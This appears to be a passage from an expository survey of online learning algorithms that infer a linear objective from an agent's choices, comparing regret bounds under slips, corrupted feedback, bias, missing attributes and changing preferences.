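In November 2026, Sakaue removed the horizon from the bound of 2025 and improved its dependence on d. The starting point is the October learner, which removes old stretches from its metric. Sakaue adds a parameter ε, at most 1, that controls how cautious the learner is. A smaller ε means shorter steps and smaller stretches, so a wrong correction does less damage but the learner also takes longer to reach w*. Under unit-ball scaling, the regret against the actual choices is at most

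40√d/ε + 2εD_T,

with √d rounded up to a whole number. For the doctor with a hundred attributes and D_T = 10,000, this bound is 20,400 at ε = 1, about 5,700 at ε = 0.14 and 40,200 at ε = 0.01. If the doctor never slipped, ε = 1 would be best, with a bound of 400.

The learner does not know D_T, so it runs several copies with different values of ε. Copy i starts in round 2ⁱ with ε_i = 2⁻ⁱ/8, so 20 copies are running after a million rounds. The learner is still proper because its estimate is a weighted average of the copies' estimates.

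The agent corrects only the recommendation based on the average, and every copy learns from that correction. The learner scales the correction slightly down for copies whose estimates fit it better than the average does, and slightly up for copies whose estimates fit it worse. This scaling creates negative terms in the proof that cancel the error from averaging.

A standard way of mixing the copies would add a factor of log log T to the bound, because the number of copies grows like log T. Sakaue instead arranges the copies in a chain of two-way choices. The first choice is between the copy with the largest ε_i and a combination of all the others, the second is between the copy with the next largest ε_i and a combination of the rest, and so on. Each choice adds a term to the regret bound, and each term is twice the previous one. For copy i, the terms add up to order √d/ε_i, no more than the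 order of that copy's own bound.

Copy i also misses the first 2ⁱ − 1 rounds, but the loss in those rounds is again at most of order √d/ε_i. The mixture therefore does about as well as the best copy, and its regret against the actual choices is of order

√d + d^(1/4) · √D_T.

For the doctor, this expression is about 330, while the MetaGrad expression from 2025 is about 5,100. Both figures omit constants, and Sakaue does not work out the constant for the mixture.

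For non-negative weights that add up to one, where the bound for perfect choices is of order log(d + 1), slips raise it to order

log(d + 1) + √(D_T · log(d + 1)).

For the doctor, this is about 220. The mixture takes more computation than CoRectron.

### Why the best actions are a harder standard

The square-root dependence on D_T is possible only for the regret against the actual choices. Sakaue shows this with an example that has a single attribute, whose weight is either 1 or −1. Every menu contains the actions −1, 0 and 1, and the agent always chooses 0. The best action is worth 1 and the chosen action is worth 0, so the agent loses 1 in every round and D_T = T.

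The learner sees the same menus and choices whether the correct weight is 1 or −1. Recommending 1 loses nothing if the weight is 1 and loses 2 if it is −1. Recommending −1 does the reverse, and recommending 0 loses 1 in both cases. Each recommendation therefore loses an average of 1 over the two weights, so for at least one of them the expected regret against the best actions over T rounds is at least T = D_T.

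The regret against the best actions must therefore include a term the size of D_T, and Sakaue's bound implies that little more is necessary. For any η between 0 and 1, the square-root term is at most ηD_T plus a term of order √d/η, so the regret against the best actions is at most (1 + η)D_T plus a term of the same order. For linear objectives, this bound improves on the soft vote's, although the soft vote also handles non-linear objectives.

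### Corrupted rounds

In another line of research, an adversary can falsify some of the corrections. In the cutting-plane game, a false answer puts w* on the wrong side of the plane. Let C be the total violation, the sum of the distances from w* to the plane over rounds with false answers. The learner's score counts only its losses in rounds with true answers.

Cai and colleagues' learner, with its constants adjusted, loses at most 14d + 6C in the game. But it must know an upper bound on C in advance, because a larger C requires shorter steps. Cai and colleagues explain that no choice of step sizes would remove this requirement. Their metric never shrinks, so the learner's future steps in a direction add up to a limited distance. False answers can push the estimate so far from w* that the remaining steps cannot bring it back. The adversary can then answer truthfully forever while the learner's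 loss grows in proportion to T.

The October learner avoids this problem because removing old stretches makes its steps longer again. Its loss in the game is of order √d + C, which no learner can improve on, and it does not need C as an input. Gupta and colleagues only sketch the proof. One inequality in the original argument relies on losses being non-negative, and without this assumption each violation adds three times its size to the bound. With their constants, the loss is at most 6.4√d + 3C. For d = 100 and C = 50, that is about 214, compared with 1,700 for the September learner.

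The total violation C can be far larger than D_T, the total value the agent gave up. Suppose the agent picks the worse of two actions that are 0.01 apart and loses 0.005. The game scales the difference between the actions to length one, so w* can be up to 0.5 on the wrong side of the plane. Sakaue avoids this by dividing every correction by the largest possible distance between two actions, which is 2 under unit-ball scaling. A small slip then has a small effect, and the October learner's regret against the best actions is of order √d + D_T. With Gupta and colleagues' constants, the regret is at most 12.75√d + 4D_T, so ten slips of 0.05 each add 2 to the bound.

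On M-convex menus, Oki and Sakaue count the inferior choices, N, regardless of how much worse each is than the best option. Their learner checks its list of ranked pairs for contradictions. Suppose a film club values film A above B and B above C. The club first chooses A over B, then mistakenly chooses C over B. The learner now ranks C above B, which does not yet contradict anything. The error also doesn't matter if the next menu offers only A and B. When the club later chooses B over C, the list ranks B and C each above the other, so at least one choice must have been wrong. The learner cannot determine which one, so it discards the whole list and starts again.

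The learner makes at most order d log d mistakes in a run without contradictions, and each restart requires at least one new inferior choice. If the agent makes N inferior choices, the regret is therefore of order (N + 1)d log d, and the learner does not need to know N. With 20 films and ten inferior choices, at most 1,022 recommendations differ from the club's choices, compared with 92 if the club never errs. Each inferior choice adds order d log d to the bound, even if the chosen item is almost as good as the best one. The method also requires that no two items have the same value, because the agent's choices between tied items could produce a contradiction without any error.

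| Method | Measure of error | Recommendations compared with | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGrad (2025) and CoRectron (March 2026) | value given up, D_T | actual choices | d log T + √(D_T · d log T) |
| Restarts on M-convex menus (February 2026) | N inferior choices | either | (N + 1)d log d |
| Soft vote (August 2026) | D_T | best actions | d + D_T |
| Self-normalized metric (September 2026) | violation C, known in advance | actual choices | d + C |
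| Metric with removal (October 2026) | C, unknown | actual choices | √d + C |
| Mixture of copies (November 2026) | D_T | actual choices | √d + d^(1/4) · √D_T |

### When no fixed linear objective explains the choices

These results cover agents who settle for an improvement, agents who occasionally make mistakes, and choices that are recorded incorrectly. They all measure errors against one fixed linear objective. Sakaue's November bound holds for every candidate objective w at once, with D_T calculated under that w. It therefore applies even if the agent has no linear objective, but it is useful only if some w explains most of the choices.

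Some agents have a consistent bias. Suppose the senior doctor would endorse weights of 0.6 for effectiveness and 0.8 for mildness after careful thought, but habitually chooses as if they were 0.8 and 0.6. Every choice fits the habitual weights, so the trainee learns them with little regret. Choosing drug A over drug B loses 0.12 each time by the endorsed weights, and the trainee learns to make the same mistake. Over a million such menus, D_T is 120,000. No learner can correct this from the choices alone, because a doctor who did care more about effectiveness would choose the same way.

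A learner needs a model of how a biased person's objectives lead to choices in order to recover what that person wants. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate this model has to be. They showed that an adversary can design small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identified conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and tested their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

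A tiny bias can badly mislead a learner when two actions are nearly tied. If their values differ by 0.01, an agent that chooses the worse one loses at most 0.01. But a learner that treats this choice as exact may rule out every objective within 90 degrees of w*. The bounds in terms of D_T limit how much value the recommendations lose after such a choice, but not the error in the estimate of w*.

Missing attributes cause a different problem. Suppose the doctor also considers price, which the trainee's data leave out. Which of A and B is cheaper changes at random from day to day, and the doctor always picks the cheaper one, so the choices look random to the trainee. Equal weights on effectiveness and mildness make A and B equally good, which is consistent with every choice, so D_T and the regret are both zero under these weights. Yet any rule the trainee follows picks the more expensive drug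 half the time on average. If that drug is worse by 0.3 under the doctor's full standard, the trainee loses an average of 0.15 per patient, and none of the regret bounds includes this loss.

The agent may also still be learning what to choose. Oki and Sakaue note that their method would need new ideas for such agents. Bounds in terms of D_T depend on how quickly the agent improves. If the agent's total shortfall grows like √T, it is about 1,000 after a million rounds. The November bound is then of order T^(1/4) for a fixed number of attributes. With a hundred attributes, it is about 110 after a million rounds, ignoring constants.

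If the agent's preferences change, the errors may never become rare. On M-convex menus, the restarts also help when preferences change. Choices that follow a single ranking never contradict each other, so the learner restarts only if the ranking has changed since the last restart. With 20 films and three changes of taste, at most 371 recommendations differ from the club's choices at the time. On general menus, the November learner lacks the guarantee that gradient descent with a fixed step size has against a moving objective. A single abrupt change halfway through can make D_T grow in proportion to T under every fixed objective of length one, and the November bound is then of order √T, like the bound for gradient descent.
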